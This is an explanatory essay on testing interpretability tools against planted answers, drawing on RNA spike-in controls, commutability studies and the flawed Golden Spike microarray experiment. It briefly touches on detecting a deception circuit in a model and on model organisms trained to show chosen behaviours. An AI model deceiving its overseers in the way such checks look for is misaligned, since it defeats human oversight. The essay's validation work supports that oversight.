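# Testing interpretability tools on planted answers: lessons from genomics spike-ins, spike-sorting simulations and planted signals in statistics

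## Why test a discovery method on an answer planted in advance?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. They might conclude from one tool that thirty components of a language model carry out a certain task, and from another that some pattern of internal numbers stands for words of praise. For an ordinary language model, nobody has a right answer to check these conclusions against, because developers choose how the model learns but don't design the resulting network part by part.

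Researchers in genomics, neuroscience and statistics have all had to test methods on data where they didn't know the correct answer. For example, a biologist who sequences the RNA in a tissue sample can't look up how many copies of each RNA molecule the sample held. A common approach is to plant something known in the data and see whether the method finds it. Planting creates ground truth, which is a correct answer known independently of the method being tested.

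### What the tools report

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate results, which it computes afresh for each input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 produces the activation 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Real networks usually then apply a nonlinear function to the result. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with the model's files can read every weight exactly and still not know what it is for.

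Some tools return a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a well-studied circuit in a small two-layer model. Given the text A B C A B, the model predicts C using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C holds the information that B came before it. At the second B, the other head attends to the position with that information, which is the position of C. Researchers commonly judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which they test by replacing all activations outside the circuit with stand-in values and measuring how much of the model's output is preserved.

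Other tools produce a dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, approximates the activations *h* at one point in the model as a sum, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed pattern from a large learned list and each α is that pattern's strength on the current input. Nearly all the α's are zero. Researchers then name a pattern by looking at the texts that make it strongest, but this can mislead them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same pattern very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

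The newest tools produce answers in plain sentences, such as "this model flatters users who mention their job". One approach trains a second language model to take in the first model's activations and answer questions about them. These answers are hard to trust because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the second model may reconstruct the original input from the activations and guess an explanation from that input. Studies have found this failure to be severe and widespread.

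Nothing in these outputs shows whether they are correct. Sharkey and colleagues observe that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and careful work does not remove this difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe three successive studies of how small networks learn group operations, a generalisation of addition. The second study argued that the first explanation was incomplete, and the third argued that both were. Better checking procedures would help, but they are also hard to validate. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that validation requires showing that a procedure separates true circuits from false ones, and the true circuits are unknown for the models people care about.

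### Counting hits and false alarms

Planting the answer in advance lets researchers test a method by counting its correct and incorrect results. The method should find the signal in a positive control, where the signal is present, and find nothing in a negative control, where it is absent.

Suppose experimenters build a network of 100 components, 20 of which make up a circuit. They run a tool on it, and the tool reports 25 components.

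| | In the planted circuit | Not in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not reported | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of true items that the tool found, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of reported items that are true, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. The other 40% of reported items are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the *expected* value of that false share, in effect its average over many repetitions of the test, so a single run gives only a rough estimate.

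The share of components the tool got right is a misleading score. Here it is 85 out of 100, but a tool that reports nothing would get 80. False positives also become a much bigger problem in a larger network. If the network had 8,020 components with the same 20 in the circuit, a tool that still found 15 of the 20 and wrongly flagged one in eight of the rest would produce 1,000 false positives. Recall would still be 75%, but precision would drop to 15 out of 1,015, about 1.5%. This case is more realistic because the parts that matter in a large model are probably a small minority. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019), a guide written for computational biologists, adds a check on whether a method with a setting meant to hold the FDR at 5% actually does so.

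Recall matters most when a tool finds nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after an analysis that covered 30% of a model's computations. A deception circuit could be in the other 70%. Even with full coverage, the result would be weak evidence unless the same tool had already passed a positive control by finding deception circuits in networks known to have them.

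The best-known negative control in this area is a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with entirely random weights. When given 300 sentences from film reviews, the untrained network produced activation patterns that correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted the answer with better than trivial accuracy.

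A random network still preserves some information about which words were in the sentence, and a classifier can use it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network *computes* sentiment. Chance correlations are easier to handle, since a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a harder case, in which effects look large compared with chance but are no larger than those from a randomised network. It cites earlier findings that feature attribution, SAEs and circuit discovery can all return plausible explanations of random networks.

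### Four ways to know the answer

Weber and colleagues catalogue the ways in which biologists obtain a ground truth, and most of them come down to four.

The most literal way to plant an answer is to add a known thing, called a spike-in, to a real sample before measuring it. Laboratories do this with synthetic RNA molecules, of which the ERCC controls are the standard set. The experimenter knows what was added and how much, but not what the sample already contained or whether its natural molecules behave like the added ones. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* gives an example of how they can differ in blood tests for fragments of tumour DNA. Spiked-in DNA may work well in the later steps of the analysis and still fail to represent how much natural DNA is lost during extraction.

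Full simulation is the other extreme. Researchers use a program to generate all of the test data, as some neuroscientists do with brain recordings, so they know every part of the answer and can produce unlimited data. Some fields have no alternative. Read alignment, the task of matching short stretches of sequenced DNA to their place in a genome, has no feasible experimental source of true answers, and every alignment benchmark that *Systematic benchmarking of omics computational tools* surveyed used simulated data. But researchers still don't know whether the simulation resembles the world. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* compares simulation to test-tube and animal studies in medicine, which allow tight control but leave doubt about how a treatment will do in patients. The closest thing in interpretability is a small network whose weights researchers derive directly from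 a program they wrote.

A hybrid test falls between these. The experimenter inserts a known signal into real data or a real model, for example by taking measurements from healthy people and adding an artificial difference to some of the genes. The background keeps its natural messiness, but its other contents remain unknown. If a tool reports the planted item along with forty others, those forty may be false alarms or real things that nobody knew about. Recall on the planted items is therefore easy to compute, but precision is hard to compute unless someone can confirm what else the background contains.

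The last way is to measure the same thing with a second, trusted instrument. For example, when a program estimates how many copies of a gene a cell has, geneticists can check the estimate by attaching fluorescent markers to the DNA and looking at it through a microscope. A commentary titled *Benchmarking* ranks data from such gold-standard experiments as the strongest evidence for validation, but warns that context matters, because a check in one type of cancer cell may not hold in another. The trusted instrument also has errors, and where both methods share an error, they will agree on a wrong answer.

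Interpretability doesn't really have this option, which is a large part of the case for planting answers. Researchers often check one tool's output with another tool. Disagreement shows that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats whether methods converge on the same features as a separate, and probably easier, question from whether any of them recovers the true ones. Intervening directly on the network doesn't settle the matter either. In a common technique called activation patching, researchers replace some activations with values from another input and observe how the output changes. *Position* (2026), which examines causal claims in the field, notes that a measurable change can travel through dormant or parallel pathways, so it doesn't establish that the circuit is complete.

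Experimenters also choose how hard the test is, whichever source they use. Weber and colleagues mention a community challenge in cell analysis where several algorithms scored perfectly on two of the datasets and none did well on a third. None of these three datasets could show which of those algorithms was better.

### When the control behaves differently from the real thing

Clinical laboratories call a planted sample, or control, "commutable" if it responds to a measurement the same way as the natural sample it stands in for.

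A control with a known answer can make results worse if the test responds to it differently than to real samples. For example, a laboratory might measure a control serum whose true cholesterol is 200 units and get a reading of 220. The staff conclude that their machine reads 10% high, so they divide all their results by 1.1. But suppose the machine reads only 2% high on fresh blood, and something about the control serum caused the rest of the error. A patient whose true value is 200 would have had a reading of 204 before the correction, and now gets about 185.

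Those numbers are invented, but real laboratories face the same problem. Makers of control serum pool blood from many donors, add extra amounts of the substances of interest, and freeze-dry the result to preserve it. In *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*, Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) compared two such controls with fresh serum from four single donors, and collected nearly 400 laboratory results for each. For cholesterol, they allowed a gap of up to 6% between a method's error on the controls and its error on fresh serum. Most of the comparisons, across six kinds of test, met their limits. Over a longer period, though, some other batches of control serum showed markedly larger errors, so a pass for one batch doesn't mean the next will pass. The organisers had already thrown out one batch for a test of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, because the results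 were far off on every manufacturer's equipment at once. This suggested that the serum was at fault, which a single laboratory with one machine could not have seen.

Commutability is a property of a control material together with the methods used to measure it. For control blood with known amounts of metals, Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs*, ask whether the results of two given procedures relate to each other on the control as they do on patients' samples. Sometimes a control fails because of the assay. Wise, Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, describe vitamin D tests that can't distinguish the target molecule from a very similar one. A control serum rich in the similar molecule will fail with those tests, even though the serum is natural.

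The same worry applies to planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues object to testing tools on networks compiled from a program, because most of the weights in such networks are zero, unlike those in a network that learned from data. A tool might therefore do better or worse on a compiled network than it would on an ordinary one.

### Planted mechanisms and planted behaviours

One kind of planted answer is a mechanism, a known internal computation put into a model. Gupta and colleagues supply 86 small networks with such mechanisms, each trained so that specified components do specified jobs and the rest don't affect the output. Researchers can then check a reported circuit component by component, as in the table above.

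A planted behaviour is a known pattern in a model's outputs whose internal cause is not specified. The networks in *Pando* (2026), for example, were trained to make decisions according to a known decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The experimenters therefore know what the output should be for any input, but not how the weights produce it. The same is usually true of model organisms, which are larger language models trained to show a chosen behaviour so that researchers can study it.

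An answer planted in the training data may not be the one the network learns. For example, an experimenter might train a network on loan records in which income alone determined approval but closely tracked postcode. If the network learned to use postcode instead, a tool that reported postcode would be correct about the network but would be marked wrong against the planted answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that actually influence the model's prediction. Even the second kind covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. Two networks could rely equally on income through quite different internal steps.

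A planted behaviour can settle whether a model refuses requests of a certain kind, but not whether a circuit diagram of that refusal is correct. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tested its measuring procedure on a small network with a compiled, fully labelled mechanism, and then on Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, where it predicted how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. Consistent with this limit, the paper claims "behavioral ground truth only" for the second test and doesn't claim to have recovered a circuit.

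## What do known molecules added to a sample reveal?

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into molecules of RNA, and RNA sequencing estimates how many copies of each kind a sample holds. A laboratory breaks open the cells, isolates the RNA and usually converts it into DNA, because most sequencing machines read DNA. It then duplicates the DNA many times and reads short stretches of it. A program matches each stretch, called a read, to a gene and counts the reads per gene. All of these steps distort the counts somewhat. Conversion misses some molecules, duplication favours some sequences over others, and long molecules yield more reads than short ones. If a gene has 500 reads in one sample and 250 in another, it may have been twice as active in the first, or the laboratory may have collected twice as many reads in total from that sample.

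The spike-ins most laboratories use to check this process come from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC), which grew out of a 2003 meeting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material* (Pine, Munro and colleagues, 2016), the consortium assembled 176 candidate sequences, and the institute now distributes 96 of them as a certified standard. The commercial product contains 92.

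### Why the set looks as it does

The controls have to be easy to tell apart from the sample's own RNA but otherwise behave as much like it as possible. Their sequences are bacterial, according to *Using Synthetic Mouse Spike-In Transcripts to Evaluate RNA-Seq Analysis Tools* (Leshkowitz, Feldmesser and colleagues, 2016), so a program won't confuse their reads with those of a mouse gene. Each control ends in a tail of repeated adenines, like most animal and plant messenger RNA, because many laboratory protocols use this tail to capture RNA. The controls also vary in length, from about 250 to 2,000 bases, and in chemical composition, since both affect how many reads a molecule produces. *The impact of amplification on differential expression analyses by RNA-seq* notes that the designers chose these properties to match natural RNAs.

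The controls' concentrations span about a two-million-fold range, from 0.0143 to 30,000 attomoles per microlitre. An attomole is roughly 600,000 molecules, so the rarest control has under 10,000 molecules per microlitre and the most common has about 18 billion. The range needs to be this wide because natural genes differ enormously in activity, and a method that works on common RNAs may fail on rare ones.

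The product comes as two mixes with the same 92 controls in different amounts. *How tool combinations in different pipeline versions affect the outcome* (Wessels Perelo, Gabernet and colleagues, 2024) lists four groups of controls, with mix 1 to mix 2 ratios of 4, 1, 0.67 and 0.5. If a laboratory adds mix 1 to one sample and mix 2 to another, it knows which controls should differ and by how much. The controls at a ratio of 1 serve as negative controls, similar to decoys in proteomics, the study of proteins.

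Before the set went on sale, the consortium had to find out whether the controls themselves worked. Pine and colleagues report a test with four pools of controls, which they added to RNA from human liver. They divided the controls into five subpools, and within each subpool the concentrations doubled step by step up to about a million times the lowest. They then combined the subpools in these proportions:

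| Subpool | Pool 12 | Pool 13 | Pool 14 | Pool 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| E | 40% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The rows for B to E form a Latin square, a grid in which each value occurs once in every row and once in every column. Each control in those rows therefore appears at four known strengths, giving a short dose series, while the total amount of control RNA stays the same. This design took four samples, whereas testing 90 controls one at a time at four doses would take 360. Subpool A modifies the standard square. It should give the same signal in every pool, so a change there would point to a problem with the whole sample.

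### The dose-response line and the limit of detection

If doubling the dose doubles the signal, a plot of signal against dose on logarithmic axes is a straight line with a slope of 1. Most of the controls behaved this way in the middle of the range, but at the ends of the range the response depended on the instrument.

Four of the six platforms in the study were microarrays, an older technology in which RNA sticks to matching probes on a surface and glows. Pine and colleagues modelled the brightness *I* at concentration *C* as

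*I* = *I*max × *C* / (*K* + *C*) + *b*

where *b* is the background glow, *I*max is the most that a spot can add to it, and *K* is the concentration that gives half of that maximum. At low doses the background swamps the signal. With a background of 100, two controls that should read 10 and 40 will read 110 and 140, so a fourfold difference looks like a 1.3-fold one. At high doses the probes fill up and differences shrink again. To measure the background, the team left one control out of all four pools and recorded the signal at its probe anyway.

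Sequencing doesn't saturate the way microarrays do, but rare molecules give so few reads that chance can distort the measured ratio between samples. A control that should give 2 reads in one sample and 8 in another might give 4 and 5. The measured ratio can be too high or too low, whereas on a microarray it shrinks towards 1.

The study also found mistakes in the planted answers. Seven of the controls were the mirror-image strand of the intended sequence, so the microarrays couldn't detect them. Another control rose and fell across the pools in the wrong order, matching subpool C better than its recorded subpool, E. Because this happened on all six platforms, Pine and colleagues concluded that someone had probably made an error in preparing the subpools. The Golden Spike dataset, from a microarray control experiment with flaws in its design, is the best-known example of what can happen when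 such problems go unnoticed.

Even when each control's signal closely tracked its concentration, different controls at the same concentration often gave different signals. The method was therefore fairly accurate for comparing the same RNA between samples, such as finding it 2.5 times as common in one as in another, but less reliable for determining which of two RNAs was more common within a sample.

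The limit of detection is the dose at which controls start to go undetected. Wessels Perelo and colleagues ran five combinations of analysis programs on three existing datasets. In the zebrafish data, the controls that all five combinations missed were those below 0.028 attomoles per microlitre. In data from the plant *Arabidopsis*, the cutoff was 1.83, about 65 times as high. The *Arabidopsis* laboratory had added only half the recommended amount of controls, which explains just a factor of two. The limit of detection for RNA sequencing evidently has to be measured in each experiment.

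The *Arabidopsis* data also show how much the choice of score matters. The measured levels, plotted against the known concentrations, gave a slope of 0.96 or 0.97, as good as in any of the datasets. But the measured *ratios* between mixes, plotted against the known ratios, gave a slope of only 0.30. Dropping the controls with few reads, which left 45 of the 92, raised the slope to about 1. A twofold error is hardly visible on a line that spans a millionfold range, but it is as large as some of the differences between the mixes.

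In *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that measured levels of the ERCC controls correlated well with the known concentrations in all 45 laboratories. Yet the study classed the data from 17 of them as low quality, because it did not distinguish differences between closely related human samples well from technical noise. A good ERCC correlation is necessary for trusting a laboratory's data, but it was too easy a test to identify these 17.

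### Finding known differences

Biologists mostly want to know which genes differ between two conditions, and the two mixes test this directly. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen control that differs above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. *Comprehensive evaluation of differential gene expression analysis methods for RNA-seq data* (2013) reports an average AUC of 0.78 across the methods it compared. *Immune and environment‐driven gene expression during invasion* (2019), a field study that used the controls to check its own sequencing runs, reports 1.0 for the fourfold and twofold differences and 0.89 for the 1.5-fold difference.

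A method can produce a good ranking and still declare few differences significant. Leshkowitz and colleagues compared eight mouse samples containing mix 1 with eight containing mix 2. At an FDR of 5%, the program DESeq2 detected only 26 of the 69 controls whose amounts differed, or 38%. It detected none below 1 attomole per microlitre. The controls it detected were not always those with the largest ratios, and concentration didn't fully explain the results either. Leshkowitz and colleagues suggest that length and sequence also played a part.

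The same team also made its own controls because ERCC controls can't show whether a program tells RNA variants apart. Mammalian cells usually cut and join the RNA from one gene in several ways, producing variants that share much of their sequence, but ERCC controls have no such variants. This can bias comparisons between programs. In the human data that Wessels Perelo and colleagues analysed, an older counting program detected more ERCC controls than its replacements did, but the replacements exist largely to handle variants, an ability that ERCC controls don't test.

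Leshkowitz and colleagues synthesised 47 mouse RNAs, including several variants of the same genes, and added them to mouse RNA in amounts that differed at least tenfold between mixes. They chose RNAs that the cells barely produced. They also split each RNA sample into several tubes and added a different mix to each. The tubes from each sample were otherwise alike, so any reported difference in a natural RNA had to be false. The team could therefore calculate precision as well as recall without knowing the full contents of the mouse RNA, which avoids the usual weakness of a hybrid test.

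| Program | Level of analysis | Planted differences found | Reported differences that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partek | Variant | 40% | 68% |
| Cuffdiff | Variant | 21% | 19% |
| EBSeq | Variant | 88% | 95% |
| Partek | Gene | 45% | 27% |
| Cuffdiff | Gene | 55% | 7% |
| DESeq2 | Gene | 69% | 7% |

The FDR threshold was 5% throughout, though the EBSeq figures come from comparing all the mixes at once instead of in pairs. Two programs had actual false discovery rates close to 5% for whole genes, but none did for variants. When the researchers replaced a catalogue of about 33,000 known variants with one of about 136,000, false findings rose to 91% of Partek's results, and Cuffdiff found nothing. The experiment had only two biological replicates of each condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger studies. The ERCC controls alone could not have revealed that error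 rates differed between genes and variants.

### Using the controls to correct the data

Many laboratories also use spike-ins to correct their data, a step called normalisation. The controls must be much more reliable for this than for testing a method, because an error in a control's recorded dose spreads to the measurement of every gene in the sample, instead of just making the method's score slightly wrong.

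Suppose a laboratory adds equal amounts of control RNA to two cells, and the second cell contains twice as much RNA of its own as the first. The sequencer returns 10,000 reads for each cell.

| | Control reads | Cell's own reads | Cell's own reads after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Cell 2 | 526 | 9,474 | 18,000 |

Before correction, the cells look almost identical. Multiplying all of cell 2's counts by 1,000/526 makes the controls match and recovers the twofold difference. The usual alternative is to assume that most genes don't change and scale the samples until most genes match, which would erase the difference. *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins* (2019) argues for spike-ins from the growing number of known examples where RNA levels change globally between cell states.

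*Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization* (Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues, 2017) identifies two assumptions behind the correction. Every cell must receive the same amount of control RNA, and anything that changes the efficiency of the process in a given cell must affect the control RNA and the cell's own RNA equally. If a pipette delivers 10% too much control RNA to one cell, all of that cell's genes will appear about 9% less active than they are.

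Critics doubt both assumptions. Tung, Blischak and colleagues (2017) object in *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* that spike-ins don't go through all the steps that a cell's own RNA does. Laboratories typically add ERCC controls after isolating the RNA, so the controls don't show earlier losses. Some laboratories add them sooner, as researchers did for *Distinct transcription kinetics of pluripotent cell states*, putting them in while breaking the cells open so that losses during purification would affect the controls too. Even then, the controls start out as free RNA and don't have to be released from the cell as its own RNA does.

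In their review *Nanopore direct RNA sequencing and the epitranscriptome*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that ERCC controls don't reproduce the folded shapes of natural RNA or the way it breaks down. If the measurement process captures the controls with a different efficiency than natural RNA, their counts may be a poor guide to how the rest of the sample was measured.

Tung and colleagues took stem cells from three people and processed each person's cells on three separate plates, which left 564 usable cells. They discarded one plate because nearly all of its samples contained too much ERCC control RNA, apparently through a pipetting error. In the remaining plates, the controls should have varied only for technical reasons, since they had nothing to do with whose cells were in the well. Yet for a typical control, differences between people accounted for 9% of the variation and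 differences between plates for only 5%. Because the controls varied with the biological difference that the researchers wanted to measure, correcting with them could remove part of that difference or create a false one.

This is worrying but not decisive, because the study included only three people and a separate test on the total ERCC count per cell gave a weaker result (P = 0.08). Some of the variation may also be harmless. In the table above, the controls got 1,000 reads in one cell and 526 in the other even though both cells received equal amounts, and the correction relies on that drop. Tung and colleagues counted tagged molecules instead of raw reads, which should weaken this effect, so the effect may not explain their whole result. They concluded that ERCC controls can't correct for differences between plates, though they still used them to adjust for some differences between individual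 samples.

### Measuring how far the controls can be trusted

Lun and colleagues tested the two assumptions directly by adding both the ERCC set and the Spike-in RNA Variants (SIRV), a commercial set that, unlike ERCC, includes variants of the same gene, to the same wells. Each well of a 96-well plate held the contents of a single mouse cell. The researchers added the two sets separately to two-thirds of the wells and as a ready-made mixture to the rest.

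For every well they took the logarithm of the ratio between total ERCC reads and total SIRV reads. Anything that affects both sets equally, such as an inefficient reaction, cancels out of this ratio. The variance of the ratio across wells is then

separate: 2σ² + *r*
premixed: *r*

where σ² is the variance from pipetting one set and *r* covers everything else, including random noise in sequencing and any difference in how the two sets respond to conditions in a well. With a premixed solution, a pipetting error changes both sets by the same factor, so σ² drops out. Half the difference between the two variances is σ².

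On four plates, with two types of cell, σ² was so small that no plate showed a significant difference between separate and premixed wells. The remainder *r* was larger but still modest. The researchers calculated that even if all of *r* came from the two sets behaving differently, the correction for a cell would typically be off by about 8%, while the corrections themselves were typically 30% or more. Simulations suggested that much of *r* was sequencing noise. When the researchers added realistic errors to the control counts in real datasets, lists of genes that differed between conditions changed by less than 5%.

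Their analysis also answers part of the objection about capture. If the process captures controls half as efficiently as natural RNA in every cell, the factor of one half cancels when cells are compared. Unequal capture distorts the comparison only if the ratio between the two efficiencies varies from cell to cell.

Lun and colleagues measured this gap between two synthetic sets of RNA, but the gap that matters is between synthetic and natural RNA, which they acknowledge is probably larger. They reason that ERCC and SIRV molecules differ enough in length and composition to give a rough idea of its size, which is plausible but untested. They considered using RNA from another organism as one of the two sets but decided against it because adding the same amount reproducibly would have been hard.

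The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lun and colleagues compared wells on the same plate and explicitly left out the use of spike-ins to correct for differences between batches, a use for which Tung and colleagues had found them inadequate. If someone dilutes the spike-ins wrongly for a whole plate, every well gets the same wrong amount, so the variance between wells stays low. The evidence supports using spike-ins to compare cells within a plate, but it is much weaker for comparisons across plates. Lun and colleagues make no claim about using spike-ins to count the absolute number of molecules in a cell.

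### Controls for newer measurements

The latest sequencing methods measure things that the ERCC set was not designed to test. In nanopore direct RNA sequencing, a motor protein feeds an RNA molecule through a tiny pore, and a program works out the sequence from changes in an electric current. The RNA is not converted into DNA first, so the method can also detect chemical modifications that cells make to individual bases, which conversion usually erases.

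Zhang and colleagues recommend ERCC controls for the range and the limit of detection, and SIRVs for telling variants apart. For modifications, laboratories synthesise RNA with a known modification at known positions as a positive control, and the same sequence without the modification as a negative control.

These controls are simpler than natural RNA. A construct usually has one type of modification, while a natural molecule may have several close together that distort each other's signals. The share of molecules carrying the modification and the sequences around it are also often unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues therefore want laboratories to test natural RNA too, by disabling the enzyme that makes a given modification. If a program detects that modification correctly, the signal it reports at the enzyme's target sites should then weaken or disappear.

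## How can a flawed control experiment mislead a field?

In 2005 a group of biologists published a control experiment meant to show which methods of analysing microarrays worked best. The choice mattered because two methods applied to the same data could produce lists of changed genes that overlapped by as little as 60–70%. The Golden Spike dataset, as it became known, contained far more known answers than any earlier control of its kind. Within three years, other researchers had used it to rank the same methods in contradictory orders. Irizarry, Cope and Wu (2006), in *Feature-level exploration of the Choe et al. Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset*, had argued that nobody should use it to rank methods.

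### The experiment and its first results

Earlier control experiments on arrays made by Affymetrix added 11 or 42 known RNAs to a natural sample with unknown contents, much as laboratories do with ERCC controls. Choe, Boutros and colleagues (2005), in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips revealed by a wholly defined control*, instead built the whole sample from 3,860 known fruit fly RNAs. They made two versions, a control sample and a spiked sample, and ran each on three arrays. The spiked sample held 1,309 of the RNAs at 1.2 to 4 times their level in the control sample, and the rest at the same level.

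Each array has 14,010 probe sets, which are groups of short DNA probes that each measure one gene.

| Probe sets | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 1,331 | Higher in the spiked sample |
| Equal | 2,535 | No change |
| Empty | 10,131 | No change, because the matching RNA is in neither sample |
| Mixed | 13 | Unclear, because several RNAs match in part |

Half of the probes in a set match their RNA exactly. The others have one wrong base and measure how much stray RNA sticks to the probes. An analyst has to combine these readings into one number per gene, make the arrays comparable, and test which genes changed. Choe and colleagues compared about 150 ways of doing the first two steps, along with three statistical tests. They got the best results by correcting for stray RNA with the mismatched probes, re-centring the data on the genes known not to have changed, and using the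 Cyber-T test, which gives less weight to large changes in faint genes.

This route found about 71% of the raised RNAs at a true FDR of 10%. It found 93% of those raised at least twofold, but none of those raised only 1.2-fold. Choe and colleagues also reported that a standard method underestimated the FDR. The true figure was 18% when the estimate was 5%, and 30% when the estimate was 10%.

### One dataset, several winners

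Three later teams, led by Liu, Hochreiter and Chen, used the same six arrays to compare programs for the first step, combining the probe readings. *A comprehensive re-analysis of the Golden Spike data* (Pearson, 2008) sets their results and analysis choices side by side. The ranking of the programs matters more here than their names.

| Team | Result | How the team decided which genes changed | Direction counted |
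|---|---|---|---|
| Choe | Modified MAS 5.0 beat RMA and GCRMA | Three versions of the t-test | Either |
| Liu | multi-mgMOS beat Choe's method | Cyber-T and PPLR | Up |
| Hochreiter | FARMS beat RMA, which beat MAS 5.0 | SAM, a modified t-test | Up |
| Chen | DFW and GCRMA beat RMA, FARMS and Choe's method | Size of the change alone | Either |

In each case, the team had developed or assembled the winning method, or one of the winning methods. This could happen without any dishonesty, because there were so many reasonable ways to run the comparison. Pearson counts six choices: the program, any re-centring afterwards, the test, the direction of change, which genes count as true positives, and which count as true negatives.

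Pearson then ran the combinations and scored them by AUC. Ranking genes by the size of the change gives FARMS a score of 0.938 and multi-mgMOS 0.920. With an ordinary t-test, multi-mgMOS scores 0.938 and FARMS 0.847. Neither program is better in general, and a comparison using only one of these methods would not have shown this.

The best method also depended on which part of the score analysts looked at. Multi-mgMOS with PPLR had the highest overall AUC, 0.951. But biologists usually follow up a short list of genes, so they care most about performance when false positives are rare, and other combinations did better at most false positive rates below 4%. RMA with a simple ranking by size also did better for medium and large changes. Several of the papers re-centred the data with a smoothing curve without reporting its smoothness setting.

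### Three flaws in the design

In the published version of their critique, *Feature-level exploration of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset* (2006), Irizarry and colleagues describe three problems with the design.

The concentrations of the spiked-in RNAs were too high. In a typical experiment fewer than 10% of genes exceed a certain brightness, but over 80% of the spiked-in RNAs did, which made them unusually easy to measure. Choe and colleagues had estimated that the average concentration was normal, but they didn't know the concentrations of individual RNAs. A similar worry applies to fine-tuned language models when the planted behaviour is unusually easy to read.

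In the Golden Spike experiment, about 10% of the genes went up and none went down. Many methods make arrays comparable by assuming that few genes change, or that increases and decreases roughly balance, so they were bound to perform poorly. In a reply printed with Irizarry and colleagues' critique, Choe's team answered that researchers can hardly ever check these assumptions in a real experiment. They argued that it is circular to judge such methods on data assumed to satisfy them, and that the assumptions could easily fail when biologists compare two different tissues. Both sides have a point, so a ranking from the Golden Spike data applies at best to similarly unbalanced experiments.

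Concentration was also confounded with the size of the change. The raised RNAs were on average about three times as bright as those with no planned change, so a method that only favoured bright genes would appear to detect some of the differences.

### Why the empty probe sets were bad negatives

A fourth problem was accidental. All four teams had understandably counted both the equal and the empty probe sets as "unchanged", but Irizarry and colleagues found that the two groups behaved very differently.

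The likely cause is the amount of labelled RNA, the only RNA that glows. Because Choe's team raised some RNAs and lowered none, the spiked sample had almost twice as much labelled RNA as the control. They added unlabelled RNA to the control, which equalized the total amount of RNA but left this difference in labelled RNA. Schuster, Blanc and colleagues (2007) found in *Estimation and correction of non-specific binding in a large-scale spike-in experiment* that the empty probe sets were 50% brighter on the spiked arrays, and attribute this to the extra labelled RNA sticking to the wrong probes.

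An invented example shows how this distorts the scores. Suppose stray RNA adds 100 units of brightness to every probe set on the control arrays and 150 on the spiked arrays, and an RNA that is present adds another 1,000 units in the control sample. The 72% of probe sets that are empty will then be 1.5 times as bright on the spiked arrays, so an analyst who assumes that most genes don't change will divide all the ratios by 1.5.

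| | Control | Spiked | Ratio | Ratio after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100 | 150 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Raised by 20% | 1,100 | 1,350 | 1.23 | 0.82 |

The RNA that went up by 20% now appears to have gone down by 18%. If the analyst counts changes in either direction, this RNA still ranks above all 10,131 empty probe sets, though below the 2,535 equal ones. With no noise, that gives an AUC of 0.80, but only because the analysis detects a decrease that never happened. If the analyst counts only increases, the same data give an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing.

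Pearson found this effect in the real data. Chen's team had reported that DFW was best at detecting the 1.2-fold increases. When Pearson separated increases from decreases, the methods that had seemed strong were mainly detecting decreases. Most of their advantage disappeared when Pearson used only the equal probe sets as negatives. The methods then did slightly better than guessing at finding increases and slightly worse at finding decreases, which is believable for such a small change.

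The empty probe sets were also much dimmer than the raised ones. Pearson points out that brightness alone would have separated the raised probe sets from the combined negatives quite well. A method could therefore score highly by recognising which RNAs were present, without detecting any change.

A good negative control resembles the positives in everything except the property being tested. The equal RNAs came close, since they went through the same preparation and were present in both samples, but the empty probe sets did not. A test of circuit-finding tools could go wrong in the same way if every component outside the planted circuit were inactive, because a tool that only detected activity would appear to find the circuit.

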